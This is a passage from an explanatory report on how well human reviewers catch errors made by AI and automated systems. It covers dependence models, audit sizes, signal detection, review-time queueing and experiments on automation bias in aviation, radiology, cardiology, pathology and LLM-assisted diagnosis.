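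### Degrees of dependence

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with people. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes an operator who has to reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance. The system works if he opens either one. If he forgets each valve once in 100 times and the two lapses are independent, he will forget both, and the system will fail, once in 10,000 times. But if he always forgets both valves when he forgets one, the system will fail once in 100 times.

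Their method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence between one task and the next. Let *k* be the probability that a person fails at the second task if the first has no influence on it. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) states the formulas below, which give the probability that the person fails at the second task after a failure at the first.

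Here the first failure is a wrong draft and the second is the doctor's failure to catch it. THERP deals with two human actions, so this use goes beyond what the method covers. The base miss rate *k* is 0.1, and the last column shows the result for the 80 wrong drafts from the earlier clinic.

| Dependence | Formula | Reviewer's miss rate | Wrong drafts missed, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 8 |
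| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 14.5% | 12 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 22.9% | 18 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 55% | 44 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 80 |

At high dependence, better training would help little, because even a doctor whose *k* was zero would miss half of the wrong drafts. The hospital would gain more by making her judgement less dependent on the draft, for instance by having her write down her own answer before she reads it.

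Choosing a level is largely guesswork, though. The three middle formulas give complete dependence weights of 5, 14 and 50 per cent. Yang and Park point out that these weights never had a documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from the errors of student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions they got values from 20 to 100 per cent, all higher than THERP's moderate level. Each value is based on only one or two occasions, out of 12 to 16 trials, when the same student failed at both actions. High values were more likely because every pair had at least one such occasion. The estimates are a sensible start, but a hospital could not use them to choose a row of the table.

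### An audit of shared errors

A hospital could instead measure the overlap on its own cases. Amoei and colleagues propose that a clinician first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the AI system's answer. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the system on the same information and scores both answers against a standard it chose in advance. Their worked example uses 1,000 cases.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
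|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

In the 80 cases, only the clinician is wrong, and the AI system's answer might help her correct the error. In the 60, only the AI system is wrong, and she might adopt its error. In the 15, or 1.5 per cent of all cases, both are wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 9.5 per cent of 7.5 per cent of cases, or 0.71 per cent, so they fail together about twice as often as they would by chance. These figures are illustrative. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a table for its own cases.

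The clinician herself errs on 20 per cent of the cases the AI system gets wrong (15 of 75), compared with 9.5 per cent of cases overall. In THERP's terms, this is a weight of about 12 per cent, between low and moderate dependence. The weight may rise once she can see the drafts. A clinician's answer can also influence a model's. In one trial cited by Amoei and colleagues, a model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3 per cent when it answered first. They therefore recommend repeating the audit with clinicians who are using the system.

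When the clinician and the AI system disagree, as they do in 140 of the example's 1,000 cases, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to a second clinician. If the second clinician decided 90 per cent of these cases correctly, 14 errors would remain, plus the 15 shared failures. The error rate would be 2.9 per cent, compared with 9.5 for the first clinician alone and 7.5 for the AI system alone. Even a perfect second clinician could not bring it below 1.5 per cent, unless the first clinician and the AI system gave different wrong answers in some of the 15 shared failures, so that those cases were sent on too. The second clinician might get fewer than 90 per cent right, because cases on which a clinician and an AI system disagree are probably harder than average.

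Amoei and colleagues give 1,000 cases as a minimum for seeing about ten events of a kind that occurs in 1 per cent of cases, and say that this is too few for a precise estimate. They suggest, as an example, that a hospital reject a system if shared failures exceed 1.2 times the number expected under independence. If a clinician's errors and an AI system's errors really were independent, the hospital would expect seven shared failures in 1,000 cases, but could be confident that the pair met the limit only if it saw two or fewer. The pair would therefore pass only 3 per cent of audits of that size. With 20,000 cases, they would pass 60 per cent of the time, and with about 40,000, 90 per cent of the time.

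Few hospitals can pay experts to judge 40,000 cases, and each new version of the software would need another audit. A looser limit would require fewer cases but allow more overlap. For rarer failures, proving that the overlap is small becomes infeasible. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. A modest audit is more likely to show that the overlap is alarmingly large than to prove that it is small.

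### Why rare errors are easy to miss

So far the catch rate and the false-correction rate have been fixed, but a more suspicious doctor will catch more errors and also change more correct answers. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell signal from noise, describes this tradeoff.

Suppose the doctor forms an impression of how wrong each draft looks. Wrong drafts look worse on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. She flags every draft that looks worse than a certain threshold. Her sensitivity, *S*, is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and correct drafts, in standard deviations. If *S* is 2 and she sets her threshold halfway between the two averages, she flags 84 per cent of wrong drafts and 16 per cent of correct ones.

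That threshold is best if half the drafts are wrong and both kinds of mistake cost the same. If only one draft in 100 is wrong, it would have her flag about 16 correct drafts for every wrong one. She should then demand stronger evidence before she flags anything, and will let more errors through as a result. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, her best catch rate is

Φ(*S*/2 − ln(*B*)/*S*)

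Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. *B* is the number of correct drafts per wrong draft, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. If 5 per cent of drafts are wrong and the two costs are equal, *B* is 19 and the best catch rate is Φ(1 − 1.47), or 32 per cent.

The table gives the best catch rate for *S* = 2, with the share of correct drafts flagged in brackets.

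| Error prevalence | Miss and false alarm cost the same | Miss costs 10 times as much | Miss costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% (16%) | 98% (56%) | 99.9% (90%) |
| 5% | 32% (0.7%) | 75% (9%) | 97% (43%) |
| 1% | 10% (0.05%) | 44% (1.6%) | 84% (16%) |

The doctor is equally good at telling correct drafts from wrong ones in every cell. A catch rate of 10 per cent might therefore be the best she can do when errors are rare and false alarms do as much harm as misses, so it does not prove that she is lazy or badly trained. The same rate would be bad if the errors were missed signs of bleeding, which do far more harm than a few minutes spent rechecking a correct draft. The hospital can't judge her catch rate without deciding how much harm each kind of mistake does.

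This also changes the earlier example of the improved AI system. When prevalence fell to 2 per cent, the doctor with a catch rate of 70 per cent and a false-correction rate of 2 per cent introduced more errors than she removed, because she went on correcting as before. If she raised her threshold to suit the new prevalence, she would catch only 41 per cent of errors but spoil far fewer correct drafts, and the final error rate would be 1.4 per cent instead of 2.56. But she could do this only if she knew that prevalence had fallen.

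The first calculation treated each false alarm as a false correction, which is too pessimistic if the doctor can look up the answer. She might flag 16 per cent of correct drafts, check them against the patient's record and change almost none. False alarms then mostly take up her time, and a low threshold for flagging makes sense if she has the time.

The theory describes an ideal reviewer who knows the prevalence and how much each kind of error matters, and whose sensitivity never drops. Real reviewers get tired, so experiments on rare targets are needed to show how closely they follow the curve. The theory also fits some errors better than others, since an omission like the black stools may not make a draft look any worse.

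### How long each draft can take

Suppose that drafts reach one doctor at random, 24 an hour on average, and that she does nothing else. She can spend at most 2.5 minutes on each. If she averages more, the queue will grow for as long as drafts keep coming. Below that limit, the simplest queueing model gives the average time from a draft's arrival to the end of its review as

*t*/(1 − *λt*)

where *t* is the average review time in minutes and *λ* is the number of drafts arriving per minute, here 0.4. The model also assumes that review times vary a good deal. Steadier ones would shorten the waits but leave the limit at 2.5 minutes.

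Now suppose that each draft makes eight factual claims, that checking one claim against the record takes 20 seconds, and that each claim is equally likely to be wrong. The doctor can find an error only in a claim she checks.

| Average time per draft | Claims checked | Highest possible catch rate | Average time until reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 3 of 8 | 38% | 1.7 min |
| 1 min 40 s | 5 of 8 | 63% | 5 min |
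| 2 min | 6 of 8 | 75% | 10 min |
| 2 min 20 s | 7 of 8 | 88% | 35 min |
| 2 min 40 s | 8 of 8 | 100% | Queue keeps growing |

A full check takes ten seconds longer than the doctor has. To give her enough time, the clinic would have to send her fewer than 22.5 drafts an hour or find a second reviewer. If the clinic measures only how fast replies go out, it will see an improvement when she cuts her time per draft from two minutes to one. Patients will get their answers in under two minutes instead of ten, but she will be able to catch at most 38 per cent of errors instead of 75. If 8 per cent of drafts are wrong, she will miss at least 50 wrong replies per 1,000, up from at least 20.

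A doctor with some experience would do better than this by skipping the greeting and going straight to the doses. The limit still applies to her, and it gets stricter as the AI system writes more drafts. At 48 drafts an hour, she has 75 seconds for each.

The time needed to catch one error is *t*/(*pd*). If checking a draft takes two minutes and catches 70 per cent of errors, this comes to 36 minutes when 8 per cent of drafts contain an error and almost five hours when 1 per cent do. Spending that long may be justified if the error could kill someone, but wasteful if it is a misspelt street name.

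### The numbers that hospitals seldom have

Drafting software can easily record how many drafts a doctor approves and how long each stays on her screen, but neither number gives *p*, *d* or *c*. To find the prevalence, someone has to compare a sample of the original drafts, including those the doctor approved unchanged, with the patients' records. Finding the catch rate and the false-correction rate also requires reading what she finally sent. Unaided performance is hard to measure once the system is in use, because the doctors no longer write replies without it. Shared failures are probably the least measured. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, current reporting standards for clinical AI do not require counting them.

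A small sample estimates some of these quantities more precisely than others. Suppose a second doctor rereads 500 drafts and finds 40 wrong ones, of which the first doctor had corrected 30. The first doctor's catch rate is 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 60 to 86, which is precise enough to tell a useful check from a useless one. If only 1 per cent of drafts were wrong, the sample would contain about five wrong ones, too few to estimate her catch rate usefully. Researchers therefore often plant errors, although a reviewer who meets many of them may become more suspicious than she would be at work.

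## Laboratory experiments with alarms, autopilots and classifiers

In a laboratory, researchers choose when the machine will be wrong, so they know exactly which errors there were to catch. This is harder to know on a hospital ward, where errors are rare and the correct answer often emerges late or not at all. Researchers can also give the same task to people who have no machine. Psychologists first ran such experiments on flight simulators, and medical researchers have since run similar ones with classifiers that label images and heart sounds.

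### Watching gauges beside an autopilot

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges and corrected faults. When the system missed a fault, the participant had to notice it and press a key.

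*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. The system always caught 14 of them for some of the 24 participants and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine. On average, therefore, participants with a steady system had as many faults to catch themselves as those with an alternating one.

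After 40 minutes, participants with the alternating system were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while those with a steady system caught far fewer. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the steady-system group improved but still did not catch up. Parasuraman and his colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that people who encounter a device that always behaves the same way form an opinion of it early and stop testing it.

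Whether the system with constant reliability caught 14 faults or nine made no significant difference, which is odd if complacency comes from a good record. But the subgroups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers had also told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges would be automated, although they warned that the automation was not completely reliable. In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught the faults very efficiently regardless of how reliable the system was. The trouble in the first experiment was therefore how people divided their attention, which is also a problem for a doctor who checks drafts between patients.

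The automation in the preceding experiments never issued a wrong instruction. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) added an aid that announced events and recommended responses. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each, and half of the students had the aid. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges were always right. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, did not announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

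| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 routine events, correct responses | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| 6 events with no prompt, missed | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| 6 events with a wrong prompt, prompt followed | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| All 100 events, correct responses | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The second row shows omission errors and the third shows commission errors. Because both groups faced the same six unprompted events, the difference between 41 and 3 per cent is due to the aid and not to general inattention. The 3 per cent may slightly understate the unaided students' error rate, because any response to those six events counted as noticing them, whereas routine events required the correct response.

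The aided students did better overall, as the last row shows, although according to the 1999 paper's abstract the unaided students did better at monitoring. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on routine events and about six fewer on the other twelve. If students behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop being useful once it failed on about 20 events in 100.

The aided students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Only one of them never followed a wrong instruction. Telling reviewers that a system makes mistakes may therefore do little by itself.

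Professional pilots were no less prone to commission errors. Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment in which researchers reminded pilots of five other signs of an engine fire, then showed them a false engine fire warning during simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, yet wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A reviewer who is asked afterwards what she checked may therefore give an investigator a sincere but wrong answer.

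Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both. They found the two in experts and novices, and wrote that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias.

### Rare targets and higher degrees of automation

People also miss rare things when they have no machine to rely on. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent and gave up searching sooner. Signal detection theory predicts that the catch rate will fall when targets are rarer, but the fall here, from 93 to 70 per cent, was smaller than the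 fall from 84 to 10 per cent in the earlier table for equally serious mistakes.

Automation bias cannot explain Wolfe's result, which suggests that a reviewer of a very accurate AI system has two separate reasons to miss its errors: they are rare, and the system has just offered her an answer.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis to see what happens as machines take over more of a task. At a low degree of automation, a machine gathers or sorts information. At a higher degree it recommends an action, and at the highest it carries the action out. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people knew less about what was going on and performed worse when the automation failed. These harms seemed most likely when machines went from analysing information to choosing actions.

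In the earlier hospital example, software that highlights recent drug changes in the patient's record would lie below that boundary, while software that writes "continue warfarin" in a discharge summary would lie above it. The second kind usually saves more time but probably leaves the doctor less prepared for when it is wrong. But most of these experiments used simulated control tasks, so the boundary's exact position may differ for written work.

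### Wrong suggestions beside a medical image

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists were told came from an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists time to form a good opinion of the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

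| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. The radiologists had seen the right answer on the cases in the first column, so that column does not show their normal accuracy, although many people have read it that way. Diagnostic Imaging noted that the experiment did not include radiologists reading without AI for comparison. The experiment therefore cannot show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have misread anyway.

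In a 2023 experiment, Jabbour and colleagues compared how accurately 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure with and without AI. Without AI, they were right 73 per cent of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. A deliberately biased model, such as one that attributed the failure to pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older, lowered it by about 11 points. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had supposedly used did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy, even when those parts had nothing to do with the disease.

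Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham has since made the missing comparison for mammography, using a commercial AI product and eye-tracking cameras. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed 60 cases without AI and then again with it six weeks later. In 14 of the cases, the AI failed to mark the cancer as suspicious. The typical reader caught 71 per cent of these cancers without AI and 39 per cent with it.

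False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI system wrongly marked, readers correctly dismissed 39 per cent with AI and 21 per cent without it. Perhaps a mark with a low score reassured them about a spot that would otherwise have worried them, or perhaps they had become less willing to recall patients on the second reading. The readings always came in the same order, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. If the result holds, a missing prompt is more dangerous than a false one. Chen's team advised vendors to concentrate on reducing missed cancers.

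The eye movements make the mechanism less clear. Readers looked slightly less intently at the cancers the AI system had missed, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, with each fixation lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes are small compared with the 32-point fall in the catch rate. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI system had not marked it, in which case making them look longer would not be enough.

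### A heart-sound classifier that gets worse

All these experiments mixed right and wrong outputs at a roughly fixed rate. A hospital also needs to know whether its doctors would notice if a reliable system began to malfunction, for instance after a faulty software update. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 48 participants. They call all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors working under supervision and 11 were more experienced.

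Each participant listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds, half of them abnormal, and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers said that the AI system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, then reduced its accuracy in steps. In the last ten cases it was always wrong, and the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

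Participants could notice the decline only by comparing the AI system's answers with what they heard and saw. Suppose a physician judges 80 per cent of the sounds correctly on her own and her errors are independent of the system's. The last column below shows how often she would disagree with the system.

| Heart sounds | AI system right | False alarms | Abnormal sounds called normal | Disagreements to expect |
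|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 11–20 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 21–30 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 31–40 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

When the system's accuracy fell from 90 to 60 per cent, a participant would see about two more disagreements in ten cases, which she could easily put down to chance or mishearing. Eight disagreements in ten should be hard to overlook. Yet after the experiment only six of the 48 participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5 per cent said they had noticed a change.

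Participants' accuracy with the AI system fell from 81 per cent in the first ten cases to 58 per cent in the last ten. In the first ten, they failed one of the two tests of oversight set out earlier, because they did worse than the AI system alone, which was right 90 per cent of the time. From the eleventh case onwards they did better than the AI system alone, so they were catching some of its errors. But they then failed the other test, because they did worse than participants who had not yet seen the AI system's answer.

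Schlicker and her colleagues could make this last comparison because they had split the participants into two groups. One group saw the AI system's answer before hearing the sound. Participants in the other group recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI system's answer and could change theirs. The second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes reviewers think for themselves, and the researchers expected it to help.

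Judging first did not help. In the last ten cases, the group that had done so ended up 52 per cent correct and the other group 65 per cent. The accuracy of the first group's initial answers had not declined significantly over the session, so its members were giving up correct answers after seeing wrong ones. The gap was little more than one heart sound per person, with 24 people in each group, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. The results are better evidence that doctors may abandon an answer even after writing it down.

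One possible reason, which Schlicker and colleagues call tentative, is that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI system. In the group that judged first, confidence in the initial answers fell although their accuracy did not, and the researchers report that this confidence fell sooner than trust in the system. Over the whole session, confidence in the final answers and trust in the system fell by nearly the same amount, 0.35 and 0.37 points on five-point scales, so the interpretation depends on which fell first.

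The decline always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the later cases. The mismatched pictures may also have contributed to the final drop. A doctor on a real ward would know the patient's symptoms and could order an ultrasound scan, but would also be busier. Schlicker and her colleagues suggest that hospitals and manufacturers also watch for malfunctions across many patients, as the clinic's medical director did with monthly totals in the earlier example.

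### Judgements overturned in pathology

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured automation bias more strictly, by counting only cases in which a person changed a right answer to a wrong one. Twenty-eight pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with estimates from a working AI model. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the level that a common genetic test requires.

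Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 had moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side in line with bad advice, which Rosbach and her colleagues report as a 7 per cent rate of automation bias. Another 29 had moved from the wrong side to the right side in line with good advice, so on this measure following the AI system spoiled slightly more judgements than it corrected. But the average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. Whether the AI system helped therefore depends on whether the hospital needs an accurate estimate of the percentage or a correct judgement of which side of the threshold it falls on.

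This could happen without anyone accepting the advice blindly. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI system's number almost as much weight as their own earlier one. If an expert estimates 20 per cent and the AI system estimates 40, a compromise of 30 puts the sample on the other side of the threshold. Such a compromise is reasonable when the advice is as good as the expert's own judgement, but Rosbach and colleagues found that the experts also moved towards inaccurate advice, though less far.

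Participants had to make half of the estimates within ten seconds. Advice overturned a correct judgement 19 times in each half, but the resulting errors were larger under the time limit. More experienced participants gave the advice less weight. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, and people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, so some of the 38 changes might have happened without advice, especially in samples close to 25 per cent.

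Together with the mammography result, this suggests that experience reduces people's dependence on a classifier but does not eliminate it. Schlicker and her colleagues found no effect of experience, but only 11 of their participants had much of it.

### Why the rates differ so much

Automation bias seems to affect 7 to 80 per cent of decisions in these experiments, but the researchers did not all count the same thing.

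| Experiment | Machine outputs that were wrong | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | 12% | Wrong prompts that people followed | 65% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | Misread cases among those with wrong suggestions | 55–80% |
| Chen's team, as reported by AuntMinnie | 47% | Cancers missed by the AI system that readers missed too | 61% (29% without AI) |
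| Schlicker and colleagues, last ten sounds | 100% | Sounds that people misclassified | 42% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | About half had substantial errors | Correct judgements overturned, out of all assessments | 7% |

The pathology figure is low partly because its denominator includes every assessment, even those where the AI system was right. If the expert had been right and the AI system wrong in, say, 112 of the 560 assessments, the 38 overturned judgements would be 34 per cent of the assessments in which the AI system could have misled the expert. The mammography figures include cases that people would have misread anyway, which is partly why they are high. In the Nottingham experiment, readers missed 29 per cent of the relevant cancers without AI, so only about half of the 61 per cent can be attributed to the AI system.

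Difficulty matters for the same reason. A pointer in the red zone of a gauge is easy to see, and students without an aid hardly ever missed one. Those with an aid missed them because they had stopped looking. A radiologist may study a faint shadow carefully, still be unsure, and so go with the AI system's opinion. This would explain why people watched gauges well when they had nothing else to do, while radiologists and physicians with a single task still followed wrong advice. A hospital might reduce inattention by giving reviewers fewer other duties, but reducing uncertainty requires better evidence about the case.

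Wrong outputs were also far more common in these experiments than a hospital would tolerate. Two thirds of the cases in the Nottingham test set had cancer, whereas radiologists in the Swedish screening trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) found between 5 and 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. If people treat rare AI errors as Wolfe's volunteers treated rare tools, reviewers at work will catch a smaller share of errors than reviewers in a laboratory. But there will also be fewer errors, so fewer may still reach patients.

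Researchers often write the AI system's answers themselves, as Schlicker's and Dratsch's teams did. This lets them control the number of errors but not how realistic they are. A real classifier's errors may be harder to catch than invented ones if doctors tend to make the same errors, or easier if they look absurd to doctors.

Short sessions may raise or lower the rate. A session of forty heart sounds is too short for participants to build up months of trust or let a skill fade. It is also too short for them to learn that a certain system is poor at, say, children's hearts. Sánchez therefore treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of how large these effects are in practice.

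Finally, participants' carelessness harmed no patients, and Skitka's students took part to meet a course requirement, so they may have taken less care than people who must answer for the result. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel accountable, but this made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

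## Experiments that plant errors in generative AI output

The autopilots and classifiers in the laboratory experiments produced a label, a mark on an image or a short instruction. A language model can also give reasons for its answer, and a wrong answer with plausible reasons may be harder to reject. To test how reviewers handle such answers, researchers have planted errors in AI advice, as Skitka and her colleagues did with instructions in a flight simulation. Many of the participants have been doctors working on written cases.

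### Doctors who had learned to check

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference works and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases for half of the doctors, and gave the other half error-free recommendations. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the errors as subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor.

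Three physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 8 to 20. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent of cases with flawed advice.

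The effect of a single planted error was probably larger than 14 points. If the score gives all six cases equal weight, and the doctors lost points only on the three with errors, they lost about 28 points on each of those. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, those who did lost nearer 40 points per case with an error. These figures are rough, because a doctor who got stuck on a misleading case may also have had less time for the next one.

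The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice in the 14-point difference. If doctors would score 80 per cent on these cases unaided, the error-free group gained about 5 points from good advice and the other group lost about 7 from bad advice. If they would score 85 per cent unaided, nearly all of the difference is harm from bad advice. The trial therefore cannot show whether the doctors given flawed advice did worse than unaided doctors would have.

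The experiment also cannot show that the training was useless. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so there were no untrained doctors to compare them with. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points or 25.

### Junior doctors and badly wrong numbers

Clinical experience may protect reviewers better than a course about AI. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports on 15 invented breast-imaging cases. ChatGPT generated the reports, and two radiologists checked them. Each report came with a sentence such as "AI estimated malignancy risk: 20%" and a short interpretation. The survey had two versions, and a case with a sensible estimate in one had a wrong estimate in the other, so differences in case difficulty could not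 produce the result.

| Trainees | Right management with a sensible estimate | Right management with a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Years 4–5, after a breast-imaging rotation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The junior trainees did worst in malignant cases, where the choice of management mattered most. They chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with a sensible estimate and 48 per cent of the time when the estimate was too low.

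In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The senior trainees' result looks better, but their task was different. They did not have to interpret an image, because the report already described what was on it. The wrong estimates were also far from the sensible ones, by between 33 and 80 percentage points. Someone who knows what an irregular mass means will see that a risk of 15 per cent contradicts a report that describes one. The senior trainees gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the juniors.

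Each group had only ten people. Again, no group worked without AI, so the juniors' errors under wrong advice include some they would have made anyway. A language model wrote the cases, but the advice was a number and a brief comment, which is closer to a classifier's output than to a page of argument.

### Whether a colleague's wrong advice would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu have objected to the Qazi trial on other grounds. They argue that wrong information from any source would have this effect. If a senior colleague had told the doctors that a patient's chest pain was muscular, or a textbook had printed the wrong criteria for a diagnosis, their scores would presumably have fallen too. The trial would then show only that bad information leads to bad diagnoses, which is already accepted, and would provide no evidence about automation.

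To settle whether doctors are misled more by wrong advice when they think it comes from an AI system, an experiment needs a group who read the same advice but believe that a human colleague wrote it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors score 80 per cent with no advice and 71 per cent with wrong advice labelled as AI. If they also score 71 per cent when the same words are attributed to a colleague, the AI label made no difference. If they score 77 per cent, six of the nine points lost come from believing that a machine gave the advice. The experiment should also include correct advice under both labels, because doctors who follow AI more readily than colleagues will gain more from it when it is right, and a hospital would want to know about both effects.

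Such an experiment would test only the effect of the label, not whether a language model's text is more persuasive than the note a busy colleague would have written. Testing that would require some doctors to read a real colleague's mistaken note and others to read a model's version of the same mistake, with neither group told the source.

Several experiments have compared the effects of labelling advice as coming from an AI or a human, with differing results. In one cited by Sánchez, physicians' accuracy fell to a similar extent whether the same incorrect advice was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. This supports the objection. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, an article about his own research, Spatola (2026) writes that human expertise influenced people's judgements more strongly than algorithmic expertise did.

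The largest of these comparisons found more deference to AI, but only for one kind of error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 for a student's exercise. They had a list of which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggested mark was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggested mark was too lenient. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an algorithm had. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the fair one.

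| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's suggestion | Average distance from the fair mark, AI suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label on harsh marks at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. The label had no significant effect on lenient marks, and that estimate is imprecise (confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41). However, a direct test of whether the label mattered more for harsh marks than for lenient ones was significant.

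A teacher who left the harsh mark at 5 would be 3 points from the fair mark. The average distance was nearly half of that when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and slightly more than half when it was labelled as an algorithm's. The label made a small difference, but most of the distance was there under either label. It is unclear how much of the distance the suggestion caused, because no group marked the exercise without one, and some teachers may have thought the work deserved a 7.

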